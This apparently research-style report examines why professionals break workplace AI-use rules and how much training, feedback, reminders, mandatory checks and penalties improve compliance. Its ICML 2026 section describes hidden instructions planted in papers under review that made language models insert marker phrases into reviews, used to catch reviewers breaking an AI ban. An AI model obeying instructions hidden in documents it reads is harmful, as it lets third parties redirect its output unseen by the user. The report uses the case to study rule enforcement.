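Cabana and colleagues count contradictory guidelines as an external obstacle, because a doctor can know both guidelines and still be unable to follow both. A lawyer whose firm promotes AI and whose client forbids it is in the same position. If the two instructions truly conflict, the lawyer has to break one. More training won't help, and neither will a clearer policy from the firm alone. Someone has to decide which instruction takes priority, probably in the contract with the client. The survey doesn't show how often professionals in this position broke a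 rule.

Where guidance is vague, people make up their own rules. Staiman reports that some journals want a brief general statement about AI use, while others want an appendix with screenshots of the conversation. One early-career researcher had decided to declare AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself. That is a reasonable principle, but it would exempt most language editing from declaration, and language editing is the use that authors declare most often.

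### Disagreeing with the rule

Doctors object to guidelines in general more readily than to any particular guideline. At least 10% of doctors objected in 41 of 43 survey questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 questions about specific guidelines. Complaints about AI bureaucracy in a staff survey are therefore weak evidence that people will break a particular rule.

People can also support a rule but make an exception for themselves. Staiman finds that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues'.

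A more stubborn kind of disagreement is the belief that compliance achieves nothing. Cabana and colleagues give the example of advice to stop smoking, which may raise the share of patients who quit from 3% to 5%. That is a large benefit across a country, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time can hardly notice it. The benefit of keeping client data out of chatbots is even harder to see. If 500 lawyers at a firm each pasted client text into a public chatbot 100 times a year, and one paste in 100,000 caused harm, the firm should expect harm once every two years. Each lawyer should expect to cause harm only once every 1,000 years.

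The people responsible for the rules may share this doubt. Some of the Australian leaders described the breaches they had seen as benign or the risk as minimal. One organisation's monitoring software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

### When the forbidden tool is better

Staff are more likely to use a forbidden tool when they have no good alternative. The Australian participants described databases from the 1980s, approved assistants that couldn't handle the available data, and budgets fixed for four or five years. One said that if an organisation doesn't provide tools, staff will "find a way to get the tools". In the Thomson Reuters survey, 57% of professionals reported using publicly available AI tools, while specialist products were mostly still under consideration.

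Supplying an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones but doesn't end it. Several Australian organisations found that staff kept using public chatbots after Microsoft's Copilot arrived, particularly where Copilot seemed to do less. Habit plays a part too. One participant said people were already using ChatGPT by the time the policies appeared, and the inertia had continued. In every survey of doctors that covered habit, at least 23% named it as a barrier to following guidelines. Cabana and colleagues also cite evidence that guidelines may be harder to follow when they involve dropping an old practice than when they involve adding a new one.

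If people break AI rules partly out of habit, a restriction should work faster when it arrives before the habit forms. The one Australian operator that reported no unapproved use had blocked public chatbots soon after ChatGPT became popular. But one case is weak evidence, and that operator may not know what its staff do on their phones.

### Deadlines, targets and managers

Lack of time was a barrier to following guidelines for at least 10% of doctors in 11 of the 17 cases where surveys asked about it. It was not a barrier to referring patients for mammograms, which takes a moment. AI rules also differ in how long they take to follow. Choosing one chatbot over another takes seconds if both work, while checking every citation in a long document can take an afternoon. Staiman says that declaring AI use properly under some journals' rules can add hours of work.

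Targets can make people less likely to follow AI rules. Only 18% of respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey said their organisation measured the return on its AI spending, and the most common measures were cost savings and how much employees used the tools. If an organisation tracks use but not checking, employees have little reason to spend spare time checking the tools' output.

Managers also affect what staff think they may do. Some Australian participants said that employees took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, even when formal rules lagged behind. One participant admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report, and others said that administrators with special access had installed tools without approval. These accounts fit the Gallup panel's finding that employees learn their organisation's AI strategy mostly from their managers' behaviour.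 Neither study compared teams whose managers kept the rules with teams whose managers broke them.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Disclosure rules ask people to admit something that may lower others' opinion of them. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had been used for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss of trust.

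In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. A randomly chosen group learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, which is 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations, lower. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who saw no disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time.

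Participants found the director's way of working less typical, which made him seem less committed and authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that this is why they trusted him less. The sample was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.05 to about 0.87 standard deviations. Many people would want a human to write a dismissal letter, so the result probably overstates how much trust people lose by disclosing AI help with an ordinary report.

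Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found a similar penalty and found that workers expect it. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In one, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about it. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from another person or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, sex or occupation.

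Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code. Engineers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, so the quality of the work doesn't explain the difference. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Most of these participants were judging strangers with little at stake. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what workers do when someone else's judgement of them affects their pay. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and a human-resources specialist's ratings decided who would get a second job at double pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

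Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they gave up correct answers to look independent, even though the specialist had instructions to consider only expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record did not help. Their fear of looking dependent on the AI was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, following the AI three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

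Almog's workers were not breaking a rule, and they had no way to hide their AI use, so they used it less. Where people can hide it, many will. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes them, and suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs *D* in trust, exposure costs *E* and the chance of exposure is *p*, silence has the lower expected cost as long as

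*p* × *E* < *D*, or *p* < *D* / *E*

If being caught hiding AI use loses someone twice as much trust as disclosing it, staying silent loses them less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above one half. At journals, where He and Bu found hardly any declarations of AI use, the chance is far below that. This calculation leaves out conscience and formal penalties.

If people lose trust in colleagues who use AI because it seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Reif and colleagues' results partly support this. Managers who often used AI tended to prefer job candidates who used it daily, and the penalty disappeared for a digital task that suited AI. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) likewise argues that people can infer less about a colleague from AI use once the tools are standard. However, Schilke and Reimann still found a penalty among people who knew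 AI well, and *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether AI use makes people seem less competent. Employers could also reduce the penalty by requiring everyone to say whether they used AI, since a declaration would then stand out less.

### What research on security policies adds

Information-security policies, such as rules on passwords and confidential files, are the closest workplace precedent for AI rules. *Information Security Policy Compliance* (Bulgurcu, Cavusoglu and Benbasat, 2010) surveyed 464 American employees. Employees were more likely to intend to comply if they viewed compliance favourably, thought the people around them expected it, and felt able to do it. Their attitude depended partly on how much time and effort they thought compliance would take. In COM-B terms, their intention to comply was linked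 to motivation, social opportunity and capability.

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined 95 papers on security policies and sorted the possible predictors of compliance into 17 groups. Employees' attitudes, their personal ethics and the expectations of people around them predicted compliance well, while rewards and punishments were weaker predictors. In most of this research, the same person reports both attitudes and compliance in a questionnaire, which tends to make the two look more closely linked than they are. Many of the surveys also measured only what employees intended to do.

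Intentions only partly predict behaviour. Sheeran (2002) pooled 422 studies of many kinds of behaviour and found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did, which means intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Changing people's intentions has even less effect on what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and found that behaviour changed by an average of only 0.36 standard deviations.

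Those figures give a rough forecast for an AI rule. Suppose half the staff intend to keep client data out of public chatbots and half do. A campaign as effective as the average experiment would raise the share who intend to comply to about 75%, but the share who comply to only about 64%. The campaign changes motivation, but not the slow approved tool, the deadline or the habit.

### A lawyer with two tools

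Suppose a law firm allows its lawyers to use only its own AI assistant for client documents. The assistant accepts ten pages at a time and often misses dates, while a chatbot on one lawyer's phone can read a whole file. At four o'clock, a partner asks her for a summary of a 60-page witness statement by five. She uses the chatbot because it would take ten minutes, whereas the approved assistant would take 50 and leave too little time to check the result.

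She is capable of following the rule, because she knows it and can use both tools. Her physical opportunity is poor, since the approved tool is slow and the deadline is short. Her social opportunity is also poor, because the partner praises fast work and never asks how she did it. She thinks confidentiality matters, but she has never seen a leak, and by now she opens the phone app out of habit.

Michie and colleagues sort remedies into nine types, and the table applies each type to her case. The last column is inferred from the case, not measured.

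| Remedy | Type | Barrier it addresses | Likely effect on this lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email restating the rule | Education | Not knowing the rule | None, since she knows it |
| A course on the approved assistant | Training | Lack of skill | Saves a few minutes |
| The story of a lawyer whose upload exposed a client | Persuasion | Doubt that the rule helps | Strengthens her intention, but not her opportunity |
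| Praise or a bonus for using the assistant | Incentivisation | Weak motivation | Has to be worth 40 minutes to her |
| A threat of discipline | Coercion | Weak motivation | Depends on her chance of being caught |
| Blocking public chatbots on the office network | Restriction | Easy access to the forbidden tool | None, since her phone has its own connection |
| A partner who openly uses the assistant | Modelling | Managers who do otherwise | Makes slower work more acceptable |
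| A button in the filing system that opens the assistant | Environmental restructuring | Habit | Helps if the assistant is good enough |
| An assistant that reads whole files | Enablement | No good approved tool | Removes most of the 40-minute difference |

A better assistant is the obvious place to start, and firms find the email easiest. Even with a better assistant, she might keep using the phone for a while, as staff at some of the Australian operators did, so the firm would probably also want the button and the partner's example. A longer deadline would help too, and might cost less than new software.

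Matching remedies to barriers in this way is sensible, but researchers have tested it less thoroughly than one might expect. Fischer and colleagues matched education to gaps in knowledge, feedback to attitudes, and extra time or clearer roles to external obstacles. They noted a lack of evidence on how best to turn a list of barriers into a tailored programme, and disagreement over whether several remedies together work better than one.

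Someone else could break the same rule for a different reason. Imagine a hospital doctor who dictates patient letters into a phone app and leaves out the names, believing this makes the letters anonymous. She doesn't realise that a rare diagnosis and an admission date can identify a patient, and a short explanation might be enough to stop her. In a log of uploads, her letters and the lawyer's witness statement would look much the same, so an employer would have to ask both of them why they did it.

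## How much do training, reminders and feedback improve compliance?

In medical trials, training, reminders and feedback each raise clinicians' compliance by roughly three to seven percentage points. These estimates are much firmer than anything in the surveys of AI rules because they come from hundreds of randomised trials. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on an employer's AI policy. The nearest experiments involve students and online freelancers. Within six weeks, most of the students had lost more than half of what they had gained.

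### Audit and feedback

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane review, covers 292 randomised trials. Most gave feedback to doctors, usually about their prescribing or the tests they ordered. Feedback raised compliance by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of all results showed no gain or a loss. The weighted mean was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2.

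The two averages differ mainly because a minority of programmes did very well. For example, if five programmes gained 0, 0, 3, 9 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean 6.4. If the best programme had gained 50 points instead, the median would still be 3, but the mean would be 12.4. The real results are lopsided in the same way, with the upper quartile 5.9 points above the median and the lower quartile 2.7 points below it. Ivers and colleagues also gave more weight to trials with more independent observations, so a hundred patients of one doctor counted for less than a hundred patients of a hundred doctors.

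A single firm should plan on an improvement near the median, because half the results were worse. The mean is more useful to a regulator responsible for a thousand firms, since their total gain includes the large gains at the few firms that do very well.

Ivers and colleagues also found larger gains where compliance started low, where people saw their own figures instead of their team's, and where a respected colleague they already knew delivered the feedback. Specific plans for improvement and comparisons with the best performers also helped. Comparisons with the average did not, perhaps because anyone slightly above average sees no reason to change.

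Most of these findings come from comparing separate trials, which differ in many ways. Trials that tested two designs side by side support only two features, comparing people with their peers and directing them to the most important problems. Many programmes also included education or reminders, so the whole 6.2 points can't be attributed to feedback alone.

An employer that wants to copy this needs something to audit. A law firm could pick ten filings a month, count how many citations have a copy of the source saved beside them, and show each lawyer her own figure next to that of the firm's most careful lawyers. It could not do the same for a rule against pasting client text into a chatbot on a private phone, because it would have no record to check.

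### Training sessions

Courses improve compliance about as much as feedback does. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) covers 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals. Meetings raised compliance by an average of 6.8 percentage points and a median of 4.0, with an interquartile range of 0.3 to 13. The confidence interval for the average, 6.62 to 6.97, is far too narrow given how widely the results varied.

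Gains tended to be larger when meetings were short and well attended, when the task was simple, and when researchers measured the result soon afterwards. They were also larger when the aim was to get people to do more of something rather than less. This suggests that a course on checking citations would change behaviour more than a course on what not to type into a chatbot.

The evidence on teaching style is contradictory. Trials of meetings linked better compliance to lectures, while trials of feedback linked it to interactive formats. Only a few trials compared lectures and interactive meetings directly, and their results are very uncertain. This evidence gives employers little reason to pay extra for a workshop.

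### Reminders at the moment of decision

Reminders appear on screen when people need them, so they rely less on memory than training does. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials of tools that prompt doctors while they write an order or a note. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4% of patients received that care, so more than half would still miss out on it even with prompts.

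Two features of prompts were associated with larger gains. Prompts that made doctors record a reason for not following the advice had gains 4.8 points larger than other prompts, though the true difference could be close to zero. Prompts that let doctors carry out the recommended action from the same screen had gains 4.4 points larger. For an AI rule, the equivalents would be a filing system with a required field for why a report went out unchecked, and a button that opens the approved assistant with the document already loaded.

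Prompts change records more easily than the work they document. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 trials in primary care. Prompts improved 30 of 38 descriptive measures, such as how complete doctors' notes were, but only one of seven clinical outcomes. In one trial, doctors' use of a checklist of alcohol symptoms was 80.9% with prompts and 4.1% without, but the share of patients who started treatment was 7.8% with prompts and 6.2% without.

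Likewise, *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) reports that reminders more than tripled the odds that a clinician documented a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wanted, but warns that this estimate is probably optimistic. Tick-boxes for AI rules have the same weakness. If the share of staff who tick "I have checked the sources" rises from 5% to 80%, the firm still doesn't know how many more of them are checking the sources.

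Prompts also seem worse at stopping people than at getting them to act. Nguyen and colleagues report that 54.7% of the trials that tried to increase a behaviour found improvement, compared with 9.1% of those that tried to reduce one. But the 9.1% is one trial out of 11, and counting successes ignores the size of each effect.

Some prompts restrain people. In a trial by Meeker and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues include, doctors had to justify in the record any antibiotic they prescribed for a viral infection, and their prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than that of other doctors. In *Beyond Imaging Overuse* (2026), however, prompts did not significantly reduce the number of advanced scans doctors ordered, although they raised the share of appropriate orders from 77.0% to 80.1%.

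### Getting people to stop

The closest matches to AI rules that restrict practitioners are trials in which family doctors tried to give up low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little or no good. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) found 140 such trials, more than half of them about antibiotics. It reports results as odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means less low-value care than in the group that received no intervention.

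| Measure | Trials | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Relative fall in low-value care | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | 0.86 (0.72–1.03) | 10% | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67–1.00) | 13% | Low |
| Educating clinicians, plus feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63–0.84) | 23% | Moderate |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50–0.83) | 30% | Low |
| Educating both, plus feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33–1.00) | 34% | Low |

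Feedback cut low-value care by about 4 percentage points, and feedback with education cut it by about 7. Results varied a lot from place to place. For feedback alone, Raudasoja and colleagues calculate that the odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.48 and 1.40, so a new programme might halve the odds of low-value care or raise them by 40%.

In the table, combined measures look more effective than single ones, and more intensive programmes of education and feedback also did better than lighter ones. But *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health* (2026), a review of reviews, cites a pooled analysis by Kovacs and colleagues in which single measures had about twice the average effect of combined ones. Researchers may use combinations mainly on the hardest problems, which would make them look less effective than they are. Only trials that compare one measure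 with several on the same problem can settle the question, and Raudasoja and colleagues found few of those.

Educating patients has no exact counterpart in an office. The closest equivalent may be telling clients what staff are allowed to do with their documents, though that is a guess.

### What a firm at 55% could expect

Suppose a firm finds that its staff follow an AI rule on 55% of occasions, and adds feedback. The two averages from the Cochrane review give

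55 + 2.7 = 57.7%

55 + 6.2 = 61.2%

so the firm should expect about 58% to 61%. The trials of low-value care lead to a similar answer by another route. Staff break the rule on 45% of occasions, so the odds of a breach are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. Multiplying by 0.82 gives odds of 0.671, which means breaches on 40% of occasions and adherence of 60%.

If staff face 1,000 such occasions a week, feedback would prevent between 27 and 62 of the 450 breaches. Courses would raise compliance to between 59% and 62%, and on-screen prompts to about 61%. Based on the odds ratio of 0.73, education and feedback together would raise it to about 63%. The firm can't add these gains together, because many of the feedback trials already included training.

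The range for feedback may be slightly low. Ivers and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.47 in favour of good practice, which would take the firm to 64%. A given odds ratio produces the biggest gain in percentage points when compliance starts near 50%, and some of the trials probably started much nearer to 0% or 100%. However, feedback may work less well for an AI rule, because staff may have less faith in it than clinicians have in a guideline.

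### Teaching an AI policy to students

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the only randomised trial in this report of teaching an AI policy. Many universities ask students to use AI "for learning, not solutions". The researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course in Canada to one of four kinds of instruction on how to do that, and 431 completed every stage.

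Before and after the lesson, students wrote prompts meant to help a struggling classmate learn. The researchers scored each prompt on six features, such as telling the chatbot the learner's level and asking it not to reveal the answer. The average score before the lesson was about 24%.

| Instruction | Median time | Gain at once | Gain after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
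| Comic strips with example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing the parts of a good prompt | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing the parts, then writing them, with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

Students kept most of the small gain from the reminder, but lost between 53% and 62% of the gain from each of the other three lessons. The later test may exaggerate the loss, because it was a single question on an unfamiliar topic, which students answered on paper during their final exam. However, every group received some instruction, so part of each gain may come from repeating the test or from seven more weeks of the course. After six weeks, the longer lessons had raised scores by 9, 11 and 18 points more than the reminder alone.

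These gains are much larger than any in medicine, probably mainly because of what the researchers measured. A test can show that a student is able to write a good prompt, but the same student may still ask AI for the answer just before a deadline. Students in all four groups said they had used AI for learning more than once a week on average since the lesson. Those who had read only the two sentences reported doing so more often than those who had spent 11 minutes choosing parts of prompts. Final exam scores did not differ significantly. In COM-B terms, the lessons raised capability, but the trial does not show how they affected behaviour.

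### Asking workers not to use AI

The closest experiments with workers tested a plain instruction. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid 720 freelancers, recruited through the research-task website Prolific, to summarise medical abstracts. They gave some freelancers no instruction about AI, asked some to use their own words, and explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT.

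The researchers estimated AI use with a detector. It was 27.6% with no instruction and 24.0% with the explicit one. They also made copying the text harder for some people in each group, and averaging over all the versions gives a clearer picture:

| Instruction | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| "In your own words" | 22.5% |
| Do not use ChatGPT | 18.6% |

An explicit instruction cut AI use by about 6 points. A polite version cut it by 2 points, which could be chance. The explicit instruction also warned that the researchers would be monitoring for AI, so the warning may account for part of the 6-point drop.

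Telling people explicitly not to use AI also made them less honest about using it. Among people who could copy freely, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% with no instruction to 3.0% with the explicit one, a far steeper drop than the detector found. This gap was smaller or absent where copying was harder, but an employer that surveys its staff after announcing a ban could easily mistake unreported use for compliance. Another drawback was that, among summaries the detector classed as human, those by people told not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

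In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) also tested a request to avoid AI, using a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. Suspected AI use on Prolific was 8% among the 50 people who saw no request and zero among the 50 who did. Chance could explain this difference of four people. The choice of website mattered much more, with suspected use above 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a rival to Prolific.

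Freelancers doing a ten-minute task are a poor stand-in for employees, who have colleagues and managers and work under the same rule for years. There appears to be no randomised trial measuring whether AI training, reminders or feedback from an employer make staff more likely to follow its AI policy. One likely obstacle is the number of staff needed. If 55% already comply, a trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to detect a five-percentage-point gain reliably, and more if it assigns whole teams instead of individuals. Few employers have that many staff doing comparable work, and fewer can observe whether they comply.

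### How soon gains appear, and how long they last

An on-screen prompt can work from the day the organisation switches it on. Feedback takes longer because somebody must first measure what people do. But the trials of low-value care followed doctors for a median of 287 days, so gains of this size evidently appear within a year. At the average pace in Balas and Boren's review, ordinary change would take one or two years to produce the same gains.

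Some gains disappear when the programme ends. *The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* describes a trial in 18 American children's clinics where a training session and feedback halved inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. It began to rise as soon as the feedback stopped and returned to its original level within 18 months. The paper also reports its own trial, which withdrew feedback or payments from some general practices that had been receiving them for chlamydia testing. Testing fell in every group, including the practices that kept both, so continuing a measure does not guarantee that its effect will last.

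Other gains have lasted. In *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* (2025), surgeons had received feedback comparing their opioid prescribing with that of their peers. A year after the feedback stopped, the reduction in excessive prescribing was almost unchanged. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* found that a large fall in antibiotic prescriptions for children in rural China was still present 12 months after the trial's activities ended.

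Between these extremes, *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* describes a reduction that was "moderately sustained" after monthly feedback ended. Raudasoja and colleagues found seven trials that measured results both before and after the one-year mark. The later effect was similar in four, weaker in two and stronger in one.

Gains may last longer when the new behaviour becomes routine, such as the number of pills a surgeon usually prescribes, than when people face a fresh temptation each time. If so, that would be a bad sign for rules about chatbots. But the results are mixed even for antibiotics alone, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

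There is less evidence on long-term effects, and it is less encouraging. *The Impact of National Activities on Antibiotic Consumption in Hospitals* covers 14 years and found that hospitals were more likely to show a fall in antibiotic use one year after an audit than three or four years after. The paper recommends more frequent audits. Ivers and colleagues, however, were surprised to find that programmes which repeated their feedback had smaller effects. Repeated feedback may maintain a gain without increasing it, in which case a firm would need to keep giving feedback just to stay at 60%.

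Prompts avoid some of this problem because they stay on the screen, where newcomers see them too. But staff may stop reading a prompt that appears ten times a day, and only 17 of the 122 trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled took such alert fatigue into account.

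## What do monitoring and penalties add?

Making a check compulsory can change professional conduct within months, and the best evidence is from American doctors who prescribe painkillers. Courts and academic conferences have begun to punish people who break AI rules. They catch offenders, but it is much harder to tell whether the penalties deter anyone else, and some people respond by hiding what they did.

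### Optional and compulsory checks on opioid prescriptions

Nearly every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Doctors can check it to see whether a patient is already getting pills from several other doctors. Many states at first made checking optional, and few doctors did it. A year after Florida opened its database, fewer than one in ten doctors there had created a login. New York made checking compulsory in 2013, and searches rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000.

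Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, studied 17 states that introduced a prescription database with optional checking between 2007 and 2013 and ten that made checking compulsory. They used prescription records for a random 5% of people in the drug plan of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. For each kind of law, they measured how opioid use changed after it took effect and subtracted the change over the same months in states without it. This removes national trends, as long as opioid use in both sets of states would otherwise have changed in parallel.

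Databases that were optional to check did not significantly reduce any measure of misuse. Where checking was compulsory, the share of opioid users who got prescriptions from five or more doctors in six months fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. These are relative falls in rare behaviour. About 2.3% of opioid users had five or more prescribers, so an 8% fall is just under 0.2 of a percentage point. Opioid poisonings did not change significantly.

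In nine of the ten states, the database already existed when the state made checking compulsory. Officials could already see who was prescribing what, so the law added a duty to check rather than new surveillance, which makes this an unusually clean test of that duty. Trends in the two sets of states generally did not differ before the laws, and compulsory checking had no effect on prescriptions for antidepressants or cholesterol drugs, which patients rarely collect from several doctors at once.

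Most other studies also find that broad requirements work better than narrow ones. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that states requiring all prescribers to check the monitoring database saw 8.9% fewer opioid prescriptions per person. *Assessing The Impact Of State Policies For Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* found 6% to 9% fewer high-risk prescriptions under such laws, and the effects grew from the second year. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest laws reduced prescribing after emergency visits.

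The main exception is surgery. In *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*, Constantin, Waljee and colleagues (2025) used 597,455 operations on older patients to compare 21 states that began to require checks in 2017 or 2018 with ten that did not. The share of patients who went home with an opioid changed by −0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 0.6). Surgeons may see little risk that a patient recovering from an operation is seeking opioids from several prescribers, so they have less reason to check, and a check would seldom change their decision. A compulsory check can help only where it gives people new information or makes them hesitate.

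The effect can be fast. *Impact of a Mandatory Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Rasubala, Pernapati and colleagues, 2015) found that, at one dental clinic in New York State, 30.6% of patients given pain medication received an opioid in the three months before the requirement, 14.1% in the next three months and 9.6% in the three after that. The study covered only one clinic and had no comparison group, and opioid prescribing was being widely criticised at the time. Still, a fall of 21 points in half a year is much faster than the 3.2 points a year in Balas and Boren's review.

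Doctors did not all comply, though. In Minnesota, researchers sent randomly chosen clinicians a letter about the state's new requirement to check. Columbia Public Health reports that the letters raised searches by 9% for at least eight months, so not everyone had already been searching.

### Information or inconvenience?

Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, argue that prescription databases reduced opioid prescribing mostly because logging in was a nuisance, rather than because they gave doctors information about their patients (the intended mechanism). They studied emergency departments in Kentucky, where patients can't choose their doctor, before and after the state made checking the database compulsory in 2012.

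The method uses patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the past six months. The database holds nothing alarming about these patients, so a search gives the doctor no reason to refuse them. If doctors still prescribe less to them, the likely cause is the time it takes to search. For patients who had recently taken opioids, both the information and the inconvenience can matter. Comparing the fall in prescribing between the two groups, among patients with the same diagnosis, therefore measures the effect of the information. By this estimate, inconvenience explains 69% of the fall in prescribing and information 31%. This split assumes that logging in puts doctors off equally for both kinds of patient.

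The inconvenience also seems to have reduced mostly inappropriate prescribing, since doctors put up with the search when they thought the patient needed the drug. Among patients with no recent opioids, prescribing dropped a lot for low back pain, where the drugs usually aren't appropriate, but did not change for fractures, where they clearly are.

An employer that makes staff record how they checked each AI-assisted document should expect something similar. Some of the gain will come from better checking, and some from people deciding that using AI isn't worth filling in the form. Using AI less could be useful if they give up the least valuable uses first, as the Kentucky doctors did. But office workers can skip the form and use the chatbot anyway, whereas an opioid prescription has to go through a pharmacy, which reports it to the state.

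### ICML's hidden markers

The clearest test of an AI rule under monitoring comes from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review. In the organisers' November 2025 survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on chatbots in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers decided to have both. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper.

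Every reviewer under Policy A, the ban, had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine. Their consent was not entirely free, because authors who wanted only humans to review their paper had to accept the same rule for their own reviewing. But they knew the rule and could have asked for the other policy, so the usual excuses for breaking it don't apply.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that hidden instructions in papers exposed AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. Each instruction asked for two phrases to be included in the review. The organisers had drawn the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then inspected every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

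ICML deleted the reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from its pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews. Each submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and ICML rejected the submission if that reviewer had broken the ban. It rejected 497 papers for this reason, about 2% of all submissions.

The 795 are about 1% of all reviews, and the real rate of breach must be higher. Reviews under Policy B were in the 1% calculation but could not break the ban, so the right denominator is smaller. The markers also miss people. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but news of the markers got out early in the review period, so a careful cheat could have removed them. Correcting for both problems gives

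breach rate = flagged share of all reviews / (share of reviews under the ban × share of breaches caught)

Suppose half of all reviews were under the ban, roughly the share of surveyed authors who wanted it. If the markers caught 80% of breaches, the breach rate was 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5%. If they caught 25%, it was 8%. The second guess is probably closer, since the method could catch only careless use.

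Even a breach rate of 8% would mean that most reviewers kept their word. Consent and the risk of exposure may both have helped, but one conference isn't enough to separate their effects. The case does show that with consent alone, a minority still break the rule. Here that minority was large enough to affect hundreds of papers, and almost none of the breaches would have been detected without the markers. Past reviewers surveyed by the organisers had predicted breaches that were "non-negligible, but not rampant", which was about right.

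ICML reserved the right to run a better test by assigning some reviewers to the two policies at random, within their stated preferences, and said it might publish the comparison. This would show how the ban affected scores and reviews, but not how many people broke it, because Policy B mostly allows AI use. Agarwal and colleagues' account of the breaches, last updated on 26 March 2026, does not include this comparison.

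Since reviewers now know about the markers, a lower count at the next conference could mean more honesty or better evasion.

### ICLR punished bad work instead

ICLR had asked authors to describe their AI use. It then announced that it would reject papers that hid extensive use or contained invented references. Reviewers who posted reviews full of false claims could also have their own submissions rejected.

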